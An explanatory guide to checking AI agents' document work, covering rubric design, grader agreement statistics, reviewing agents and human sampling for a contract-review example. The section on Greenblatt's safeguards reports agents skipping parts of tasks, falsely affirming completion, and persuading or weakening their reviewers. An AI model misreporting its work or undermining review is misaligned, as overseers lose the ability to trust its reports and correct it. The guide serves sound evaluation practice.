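*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared work by models from OpenAI and other companies with work by professionals in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and supplied finished work for each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables. They ranked the deliverables and explained their choices, which took over an hour per comparison on average.

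The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The written explanations still helped find missing work. For example, Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't provide it, or ignored the reference data.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%, which isn't very high, since two graders who picked either side at random with equal odds would agree about half the time.

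The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5, and it agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. It agreed with them less often when grading work by the stronger OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own work. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as lacking internet access or handling audio poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts.

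Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models, partly because their work is easy to tell apart from a professional's and partly because graders agree more often by chance when one side rarely wins. GPT-4o, for example, won one comparison in eight. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time.

Expert review is expensive. The experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable, and a professional needed 404 minutes to produce one. Suppose a professional lets a model try a task once, reviews the result, and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

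*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the professional needs to do the task, and *w* the chance that the model's work is good enough. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals. After adding the time for reviewing and redoing work, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that using it would be only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. With GPT-4o, the professional would have been slower than working alone.

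### Writing a criterion that two graders read alike

A rubric can make the review faster and more consistent if its criteria are clear. For *FinProBench*, a benchmark of financial reports, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) aimed for criteria that two graders would score the same way at least 90% of the time. They rejected wording such as "the analysis is deep and thorough" because it gives a grader nothing to verify. They accepted a criterion that gives one point for each of four named risk measures in the report.

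For the memo, the department could rewrite its criteria like this:

| Vague | Easier to grade |
|---|---|
| Covers the main liability risks | Names every contract that the table flags for having no liability cap; fails if any is missing |
| Is accurate | Every price and date matches the table |
| Gives clear recommendations | Ranks the contracts to renegotiate and gives a reason from the table for each |
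| Is concise | Is no longer than three pages |

An agent could meet the first criterion by pasting in a list of contract numbers. Wang and colleagues make this harder by linking criteria, so that a report gets credit for a conclusion only if that conclusion is consistent with earlier results. For example, the memo might get credit for the total value at risk only if that total equals the combined value of the contracts it names.

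Criteria shouldn't overlap much, or the agent will lose points several times for one missing contract. A criterion can also cover more than one fact. Wang and colleagues warn that writing a separate criterion for each fact could produce more than 1,000 criteria for a complex financial task. Their rubrics have 38 to 49, including some that deduct points for catastrophic mistakes.

A criterion can be clearly worded and still fail to catch bad work. A memo could rank the contracts and give a reason for each, yet put a €500 contract ahead of a €5 million one. Both graders would pass it on the third criterion in the table, even though it would give the department bad advice.

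### Testing the rubric on known work

Before using the rubric, the department can try it on memos whose quality it already knows. It could take a memo that managers found useful and make several damaged copies. One might omit three flagged contracts, another might contain wrong prices, and a third might keep the headings and contract numbers but leave out the reasoning. The department should also include a good memo with a different structure, to check that the rubric doesn't penalise it.

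Each damaged copy should fail the criteria that correspond to the damage. If the copy without the three contracts gets full marks, the rubric lacks a criterion or the grader isn't applying it.

Wang and colleagues put each rubric through three checks of this sort:

1. Every explicit requirement in the task has a criterion, and a grader can verify each criterion against a reference document.
2. The rubric distinguishes a real professional document from degraded or weaker versions, and doesn't reward superficial compliance.
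3. Two independent graders reach a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement explained below, of at least 0.75. The researchers revise or remove criteria that cause too much disagreement.

A rubric derived from one good memo can't fairly show that the memo is better than an agent's, because the original would win almost by definition. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by taking the criteria from other documents of the same type. The professionals' documents averaged 73.7 out of 100, and the three agents' documents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. With only 20 tasks, the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the rubrics didn't clearly separate the professionals from the agents.

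*PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, such as replacing a diagram or rearranging a slide. Two models drafted the grading rubrics, and six people then revised them in two rounds, testing them on work known to be at various stages of completion. This took about 150 hours, or 75 minutes per task.

For 30 of the tasks, the annotators made two to four attempts each, ranging from no progress to perfect completion. The researchers then checked whether the rubric's score was in the expected range.

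| Intended level of completion | Expected score | Scores in that range |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0 | 100% |
| Some progress | Above 0 and below 0.5 | 44% |
| Significant progress | At least 0.5 and below 1 | 62% |
| Perfect | 1 | 89% |

The rubrics ranked the attempts well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77. This statistic compares how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order with how often they put it in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.77 would mean that the rankings agreed on about 88% of the pairs.

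The rubrics were much less accurate at measuring how far an unfinished attempt had got, which is a problem for detecting skipped work. Many of the mismatches were between the two middle levels, where a small difference can move a score across the 0.5 line. Some mismatches at the top level weren't caused by the rubric. For example, one annotator accidentally changed the wrong slide and still expected a perfect score. Gandhi and colleagues fixed the problems they found before testing any agents, so the final rubrics are probably somewhat better than the table suggests.

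### Missing items in a high score

Gandhi and colleagues divide criteria into critical ones, which the task requires, and others, such as style. If *C* is the average score on the critical criteria and *N* the average on the rest, the combined score is

max(0, *C* − 0.3(1 − *N*)).

If a memo meets three of four critical criteria and misses one of two others, it scores 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. This formula gives partial credit, which is useful for comparing agents that rarely finish. But a memo that meets nine of ten critical criteria and all the others gets 0.90, even if it leaves out the company's most expensive contract.

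A high average score can hide how often answers miss at least one criterion. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave models 615 questions from business-school cases and graded the answers with rubrics based on the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.4% but met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 87.2% and 47.6%.

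An answer can fail some criteria and still be usable, and Patel and colleagues note that full marks may be an unreasonable standard for open-ended questions. For required work, though, the list of failed criteria is more informative than the average. The department could refuse any memo that omits a flagged contract, whatever its total score.

A rubric also doesn't penalise false statements unless a criterion covers them. An agent could meet every criterion about the flagged contracts and add an invented lawsuit.

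### When 90% agreement is poor

Suppose an expert and a judge model grade 100 criteria and get these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Expert fails** | 5 | 5 |

The two graders agree on 90 of the 100 criteria. However, each of them passes 90% of the criteria, so they would often agree even if they assigned their passes at random. The chance that both pass a criterion would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that both fail it would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

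Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

The two graders got less than half of the way from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1).

The table also shows that the expert marked ten criteria as failed and the judge caught only five of them. If those ten failures were missing contracts, the judge would have overlooked half of them, despite agreeing with the expert 90% of the time. A judge that passed everything would also agree with the expert 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and it would find no missing work.

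So anyone who evaluates a judge should also report the share of real failures it catches (50% here) and the share of its reported failures that are real (again 50%). The first shows how much faulty work gets through, and the second shows how much time people will waste on false alarms.

Kappa measures whether graders agree, not whether they are right. Two judge models may both overlook the same missing contract. In FinProBench, judges from four model families agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76, using the version for more than two graders. This suggests that the models applied the criteria in much the same way. No practitioners graded the work independently, so the result doesn't show that experts would agree with the models.

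### High agreement on factual criteria

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, reports much better agreement with experts. Its 200 tasks require agents to produce reports, spreadsheets and slide decks from files such as blueprints, charts and X-rays. Each task has 71 criteria on average.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, could look at rendered pages and run code to inspect the files. Both abilities matter because extracted text leaves out charts and formatting, and a picture of a spreadsheet hides its formulas. For 50 tasks, three experts also graded one deliverable each, without knowing which model had made it. Unlike the judge, they saw the task's input files.

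The experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of the verdicts and with the judge on 96.2%. About 69% of the criteria passed, so agreement by chance would have been 57.6%. The judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91.

Even this judge missed some failures. Measured against the majority of the experts, it was wrong on 3.8% of the criteria. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had marked as passed. If its error rate is the same across the whole benchmark, it makes between two and three mistakes per deliverable.

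If the judge had graded better work, with only 5% of the criteria failed, and its two error rates had stayed the same, its agreement with the experts would have risen to about 97.7%. But its kappa would have fallen to about 0.79, and about 30% of the failures it reported would have been false alarms. A kappa measured on one set of work therefore can't be applied to another with a different failure rate.

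Singh and colleagues found that the judge's false passes came mainly from leniency. For example, it gave credit when the right value appeared somewhere, even though the agent had committed to a different one. A criterion that counts only the value the memo relies on can prevent some of these errors. The false fails came partly from being too strict about wording, so a criterion should also allow equivalent answers.

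The study covers only the more important criteria, and the researchers removed some repetitive passing checks. More importantly, the criteria state the expected values, so each MKA task in effect has an answer key in about 71 parts, and the judge only has to compare the work with it. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, gathering the files, solving the task and writing the rubric.

The purchasing department doesn't have such a key. It can require the memo to name every contract without a liability cap, but the agent filled in the table that lists them. If the agent missed a contract in the table, the memo may omit it and still pass. The department should therefore check a sample of the table's cells before using the table to grade the memo.

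### Why people disagree about matters of judgement

A grader can check whether the memo gives the right liability cap for contract 14 just by reading the contract. But the grader has to weigh cost, risk and the trouble of finding another supplier to decide whether the company should renegotiate that contract before contract 58. Two competent lawyers may weigh these factors differently, and more precise wording won't settle the matter unless the company decides in advance which factor it cares about most.

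Patel and colleagues tested agreement on questions of this kind. In one, a model has to advise a hospital on whether to promote a doctor who is an excellent clinician but clashes with the hospital's collaborative culture. Three people who had experience grading business cases each read the case and the instructor's solution, wrote their own rubric, and graded a model's answer. They saw the automated rubric and the judge's score only after they had finished grading.

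The main results come from ten answers that all three people graded. Their rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average and differed in length by 3.6 criteria. For one answer, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with theirs, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order. The judge was also more lenient, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Rank correlation doesn't measure leniency, because adding ten points to every score wouldn't change the order. Ten answers are too few to estimate either number precisely.

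After seeing the judge's work, the annotators found 96% of its scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of cases, they preferred its score or considered it equivalent to their own. These figures are weaker evidence than the blind scores, because the judge's reasoning may have persuaded the annotators.

The table compares agreement in the three studies that used human graders in this way.

| Study | What the graders judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and the model |
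|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Whether work met shared, mostly factual criteria | 99.8% of verdicts | 96.2% of verdicts |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which deliverable was better | 70.8%, counting ties as half | 65.7%, counting ties as half |
| Patel and colleagues | A percentage score, with each person using their own rubric | 46.7% of pairs within ten points | 40% of pairs within ten points |

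The percentages measure different things, so the drop from 96.2% to 40% doesn't mean judges are less than half as good on business cases. In all three studies, though, the model agreed with people slightly less than people agreed with each other. If experts disagree about what makes a good memo, a judge can't agree closely with all of them.

The annotators disagreed over business cases partly because they used different rubrics. They would probably have agreed more with a shared rubric, but somebody would still have had to choose its criteria, and any disagreement over that choice would no longer have shown up in the scores.

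Removing every criterion that graders dispute has the same drawback. It would raise kappa, but the department might end up with a rubric that covers prices and page length and leaves out the quality of the advice. It would be better to grade the factual criteria with a judge model, have two experts assess the recommendations, and keep both opinions.

A judge can also be reliable enough to compare models but not to grade one memo. Patel and colleagues had three judge models grade three other models' answers to 615 questions. All three judges ranked the models in the same order overall, but they agreed on the order for only 35% of individual questions. Random grading errors largely cancel out over that many questions, which can't happen when there is only one memo to grade.

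Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, such as a judge's preference for its own company's models. Singh and colleagues used an OpenAI judge partly to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. Because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they compared, they saw no sign that the judge favoured it. This isn't strong evidence, since Astra might have scored even lower with another judge. Wang and colleagues tested for this bias more directly by leaving out judges from each provider in turn, and found no important effect.

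### Rubrics written only by models

Having a model write a rubric saves time, but a model that sees only the task description may not know which unstated standards a professional would expect the work to meet. For instance, financial analysts routinely include a section on risks, even if nobody asks for one. Wang and colleagues measured this problem by collecting professional standards from documents that they hadn't used to write any rubrics, then checking how many of these standards each rubric covered.

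For 30 occupations whose documents are common on the internet, a model that saw only the task prompt wrote criteria covering 89.2% of the standards, compared with 90.7% for criteria based on real documents. For 27 occupations that rely on regulatory formats, formal methods or internal documents, the prompt-only criteria covered 78.0% and the document-based criteria covered 99.1%. A model can probably draft a decent rubric for a market report from the prompt alone, but it needs examples for a specialised compliance document.

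A reference solution helps too. Patel and colleagues used models to turn instructors' solutions into rubrics, and annotators rated every rubric they examined acceptable or mainly acceptable. But Gandhi and colleagues found that model-written rubric drafts for PowerPoint tasks needed extensive revision, although the models greatly sped up the work. The reference solutions may explain the difference, but the PowerPoint rubrics also had to include working code for inspecting the slides, which is harder to get right than a list of criteria.

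The purchasing department could have a model draft the rubric from two or three memos that managers liked. Someone who knows the contracts should then add any missing criteria and test the rubric on the damaged copies.

### Automated tests have the same weakness

Software tests, like rubrics, check only what somebody thought to include. In August 2025, METR compared automated tests with manual review in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests in 38% of the attempts, but the reviewers judged none of its work ready to merge as it stood. Common problems included too few tests for the new code, poor formatting and poor code quality.

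The model dates from early 2025 and the sample was small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison still shows that a program can pass its tests and be unfinished by its maintainers' standards.

### Using the criteria to improve the work

An agent can use a list of criteria to check its work before handing it over. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert each document to images, look for faults on every page, and match each instruction to the part of the work that fulfilled it. The share of agents that inspected their work visually rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had appeared in over half of the PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

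Experts also preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. The prompt warned about particular faults the researchers had already seen, so a general instruction to check everything might help less. A fuller task description also helps, since GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the original prompts.

As with the columns of the contract table, an agent may attend only to the criteria listed in the rubric. The department can test for this by giving the agent most of the rubric and withholding a few equally difficult criteria. If the memo meets nearly all the criteria the agent saw but few of the withheld ones, its score on the visible criteria overstates the quality of the whole memo.

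## Reviewing the work with a second agent and a human sample

A transcript shows which contracts an agent opened, but not whether it checked them carefully. Finding that out requires redoing some of the work. A second agent can cheaply recheck all 120 contracts, and a person can redo the check on a few of them to see how far to trust both agents.

### Setting up the reviewing agent

For the contract review, the reviewer's instruction might read:

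> Check rows 1–10 of review.csv against the contracts. Use the attached instruction, contracts.csv and the contract files as your evidence, and ignore the first agent's report and notes. For each cell, open the contract and its amendments, find the clause yourself, and write CORRECT, WRONG or UNFINISHED with the clause number. Look for clauses that an amendment has replaced, terms marked ABSENT that the contract contains, text copied from another row, and BLOCKED cells whose file opens normally. Accept only the reasons for unfinished work that the instruction allows. Some batches contain no errors.

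The user or the harness should write this instruction, not the agent under review. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noticed that when agents start their own reviewers, they sometimes give them instructions that lead to much less critical reviews. He also found that reviewers miss more cheating when they don't know what kind to look for. The last sentence of the instruction is there because agents sometimes took his requests to look for issues as a hint that an issue existed.

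A fresh context keeps the first agent's reasoning away from the reviewer, but the measured benefit is modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. A single review in the session that had produced the work scored 27.1%, which isn't a reliable difference. A second review in that session scored 21.7%, reliably worse than a fresh one. Reviews detected only 19% of missing content in a fresh session and 20% in the original one. Song discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, and can't verify the other records.

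The reviewer needs the original instruction to notice missing work. A tidy table of 90 contracts looks complete unless the reviewer knows there should have been 120. Song's reviewers didn't do better when they saw the original request, but a reader can spot many of the planted errors, such as contradictions, without it.

The reviewer also needs the source files. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), misleading wording in a tool's output led agents to make false claims, and models from other vendors reviewed 46 of these. The reviewers rejected all 46 only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. Changing the question alone didn't help, and adding the facts alone helped only partly. If a reading tool returns the first 20 pages of a contract and its output doesn't show that there are more, a reviewer using the same tool will probably miss the same clauses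 as the first agent.

Before relying on the reviewer, the user can test it with two fake results, one empty and one that looks complete but is invented. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests its judge this way. The judge should give the empty result almost no credit and score the invented one clearly below real work. The purchasing department could use a blank table and a table full of made-up clauses.

### Asking about each item separately

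"Is anything missing?" is a poor question to ask a reviewer. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), using clinical notes of the kind that AI systems draft from recorded consultations. They took notes they had checked against the transcript and removed, added or altered one fact. Judge models then read the transcript and assessed the note.

Fox and colleagues compared the verdicts on each damaged note and its intact version. When the damaged note had added or altered facts, the eight judge designs ranked it lower 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When it had missing facts, they ranked it lower only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Judges that also had to say whether a note was complete flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the intact ones. Asking eight times or rewording the question didn't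 make these judges usable.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Doing this in separate steps detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. Doing it in a single prompt detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at a lower cost. Some of the single prompt's gain may come from extra reasoning, which the original judges weren't allowed. Both methods usually failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere.

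These rates are low, and the researchers work for an AI evaluation company. But the reviewer of a clinical note has to create a list of questions, and the contract review already has one in its table of 600 specific questions. A reviewer of the memo should likewise start by listing the contracts flagged in the table, then look for each one in the memo.

Suppose 12 of the 120 rows contain an omission and the reviewer performs as in the clinical test. The procedure with separate steps would flag about three of the 12 and three good rows. The single prompt would flag four or five of the 12 and about seven good rows. Either way, the reviewer would miss most of the omissions, so a person also needs to check rows that it didn't flag.

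### What Greenblatt tried

Greenblatt added his safeguards gradually, mostly while using Claude Opus 4.5. He started with standing instructions telling the agent to work thoroughly and resist its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored them.

He then made the agent go through an exit checklist, which included checking whether it had carried out the full instruction. This helped somewhat, and requiring it to start a reviewing agent helped more. But the agent still didn't follow the checklist properly until he added a stop hook that blocked it from finishing until it wrote a sentence promising it had completed everything. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence when it wasn't true.

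It also fixed a few problems from the checklist and skipped the remaining steps, so he made it restart the checklist from the top each time. It often documented a problem instead of fixing it. Strongly worded prompts reduced this but didn't stop it.

Reviewers were easier to fool than he had hoped. When one pointed out missing work, the first agent might call it future work or a documented limitation, and the reviewer often accepted this. Occasionally, a write-up convinced a reviewer that the agent had succeeded, even though the reviewer had been told to look for exactly the kind of cheating the agent had done. Review scores could also be a poor measure of progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. The contract instruction makes such excuses harder to use, because it allows a cell to be left unfinished only if it is blocked, and the reviewer can check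 this by trying to open the file.

Greenblatt also put a planning agent outside the working agent. The planning agent split the job into smaller tasks, reviewed each result and assigned any missing work as a new task, which helped. With Opus 4.6, he often gets good results by having another agent review the work and then starting a new worker with a fresh context.

The full set of safeguards mostly solved the problem, but it slowed the work and added bloat. He estimates that in the worst cases, measures tailored to the problem resolved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of a related one. Designing those measures also required human judgement.

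With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist seemed to make the results worse, because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Restarting the list after each problem may be part of the reason. If a 20-step checklist turns up five problems, one per pass, the agent makes six passes, or 120 steps. Without a thorough checklist, though, Opus 4.6 skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt's compromise is a shorter checklist with separate checks outside the agent.

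### Reviewers compared with instructions and gates

Greenblatt had no control runs, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested similar safeguards in a controlled experiment in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026). They are not the group that ran the procurement tests. They compared 17 designs, using seven models, on two sets of coding tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. They also had people blindly compare results from 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as a playable game or a sales data explorer. The reviewer was a cheap model that could run its own tests but couldn't change the work.

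The first two columns show the change in the percentage of tasks solved, averaged across the designs of each type. The third shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the result made with the safeguard, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one made without it.

| Safeguard | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | −3.2 |
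| Reminders during the run | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | −3.2 |
| Making the agent recheck before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | +2.7 |
| Separate reviewer | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | +13.2 to +23.8 |

This fits Greenblatt's experience that instructions help little and a reviewer helps more. Adding a separate reviewer raised the total cost, including revisions, by at most 25%. Refusing to let the agent finish raised it by 48% to 76%, although the best such design did nearly as well as the reviewer on SWE-bench Verified.

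Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the reviewer should see the first agent's transcript. On Terminal-Bench, reviewers that saw it produced larger gains. On the visual tasks, reviewers that saw it did worse than those that saw only the task and the changes, and on SWE-bench Verified the results were mixed. The transcript also made reviewing 29% to 43% more expensive. It seems sensible to leave it out by default and use a program to measure coverage.

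The visual tasks are the part of this experiment closest to ordinary office work, but their output is still software. The experiment also measured overall quality, not missing work. For documents, Anthropic's *Outcomes* describes a feature in which a second agent grades a research brief against the user's rubric without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Inventive HQ, a vendor, reports that in Anthropic's internal tests the feature raised task success by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. Inventive HQ doesn't describe how Anthropic ran the tests, so these figures are weak evidence.

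Reviewers can also be good at finding problems and still waste people's time. In *VADE* (2026), two models checked 50 finance tasks written for a benchmark. Both found all five problems human experts had found, but also flagged other tasks where the experts didn't confirm a problem.

A second reviewer from another company may catch more errors. Song (2026) reused the same 150 planted errors in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Two fresh-session reviews by the original model found 42.7% of them, while one fresh-session review by the original model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A small outside model did no better than the original.

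Two agents can also agree on a wrong answer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a practitioner's account of using agents for economic theory, warns that a flawed step in a proof would go undetected if both the agent proposing the proof and the agent checking it accepted the step. This is one reason for a person to redo some of the work.

### How many contracts a person must redo

Let *N* be the number of contracts, *k* the number the agent skipped, and *n* the number a person picks at random and redoes. The chance that the sample includes at least one skipped contract is

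1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that the whole sample comes from contracts the agent didn't skip. For 120 contracts, this gives:

| Skipped contracts | Chance with 5 redone | Chance with 10 redone | Chance with 30 redone | Number to redo for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77% | 95% | over 99% | 10 |
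| 10 | 36% | 60% | 95% | 30 |
| 3 | 12% | 23% | 58% | 76 |
| 1 | 4% | 8% | 25% | 114 |

A small sample is good at detecting widespread skipping but can easily miss a few skipped contracts. At the usual 95% confidence level, the agent could still have skipped as many as 29 contracts if ten redone ones turn out fine, and up to nine if 30 do.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every skipped contract in the sample. This is often false, because an agent can fill in a row correctly from last year's review without opening the contract. The transcript shows which contracts the agent never opened, so the human sample is most useful for those it opened but may not have checked properly.

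Suppose one of ten redone contracts has a row the agent plainly didn't check. Correcting that row isn't enough, because the result is compatible with as many as 45 contracts having unchecked rows. If the cause is clear, such as one subagent that ignored amendments, it makes sense to redo that subagent's batch and draw a new sample from the rest. If there's no clear cause, somebody should recheck everything. Somebody should also recheck everything, without sampling first, if the conclusion depends on every item, as when the agent reports that none of the contracts allows early exit.

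### Sampling where agents tend to skip

Agents skip some parts of a task more than others. Greenblatt's agents, for example, mostly skipped harder parts and tended to start skipping late in a run. In the contract review, skipped steps are more likely in long contracts, poor scans, contracts with many amendments or unusual terms, and contracts the agent reached last.

Suppose 30 contracts fall into this group, and the agent skipped five of them and one of the other 90. A random sample of 12 from all 120 has a 48% chance of including a skipped contract. If the person instead picks nine at random from the 30 and three from the 90, the chance rises to 86%. But if all six skipped contracts are among the 90, the chance falls to 19%, and sampling only from the 30 would miss them all.

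A weighted sample also needs a weighted estimate. If three of the nine hard contracts in the sample have problems and none of the three others do, the estimate is 10 problem contracts among the 30 hard ones and none among the other 90. Dividing three by 12 would instead give a rate of 25%, or 30 contracts in all.

When several subagents share the work, the sample should include something from each. If one of twelve subagents skips its entire batch of ten contracts, a random sample of 12 has a 33% chance of including none of them. Picking one contract from every batch guarantees that the sample includes a skipped one. The user should draw the sample after the agent finishes, so that the agent can't prepare those contracts more carefully.

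### How well people catch errors

People often adopt an AI's answer when they see it first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 difficult questions. Seeing a model's suggestions made people more accurate on the 46 questions the model got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it got wrong. This pattern didn't appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. Someone who redoes a contract should therefore fill in a blank row before looking at the agent's row.

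Seeing what the agent did isn't enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used the web. When the task was to find all of a site's appetizers with tuna, five of ten attempts ended with a wrong result. In most of these, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section. A later study with 12 participants tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

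In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Participants readily found the agent's mistake when it made a visible check fail, but often missed a defect when the checks passed, and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A skipped contract also causes no visible failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites other studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

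How well human review catches errors varies a lot across medical studies. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements. But *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note.

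If the agent has skipped 30 contracts and the reviewer recognises only a third of the skipped ones, the chance that a sample of ten reveals a problem falls from 95% to about 59%. A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the rows they check. A list of approvals won't show this because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, it looks the same whether the reviewer examined the work or just approved it.

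If a reviewer checks contracts by redoing them at 20 minutes each, ten take over three hours and 76 take about 25 hours. Checking can be much quicker than doing the work, as it was for the experts in GDPval. But *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that some checks require nearly as much thought as the work itself. For example, judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis.

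### Choosing how deeply to review

Let *p* be the chance that the agent skipped an item or got it wrong, *r* the chance that the reviewer would notice, *L* the cost of missing the problem, and *c* the cost of checking one item. Checking the item is worthwhile if

*prL* > *c*.

Suppose redoing a contract takes €20 of a reviewer's time, at €60 an hour, and the reviewer notices every problem. If a missed problem costs €200 on average, checking saves money when more than 10% of the remaining contracts have a problem. The reviewer can redo 30 at random. If all 30 are fine, at most nine of the other 90, or 10%, are likely to have a problem, so it's reasonable to stop. This rule is cautious because the true number is probably lower than nine.

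If a missed problem costs €2,000, checking saves money whenever more than 1% of the contracts have one. A single bad contract among the 90 outside the sample would exceed that rate, and a clean sample of 30 can't rule that out. Unless the company has good evidence from earlier jobs that the agent misses problems in fewer than 1% of contracts, somebody should redo all 120, which costs €2,400.

A careless check is less useful, since a reviewer who notices only half the problems prevents only half the losses. The remedy is usually to check more carefully, because the contracts are no safer than before.

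A reviewing agent can be worth using even when human checks aren't. Suppose it costs €0.50 per contract, catches a quarter of the problems and wrongly flags 3% of the good contracts, each of which costs €20 for a person to clear. The total cost is then about €1.10 per contract. If each missed problem costs €200, the agent pays for itself when a little over 2% of the contracts have a problem, compared with 10% for a person.

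The costs also differ between contracts, so the company should apply the rule to each group separately. If a missed liability clause in one large contract could cost €50,000, that contract is worth checking even if the chance of a problem is only 0.04%, and a person should read it regardless of the sample's results.
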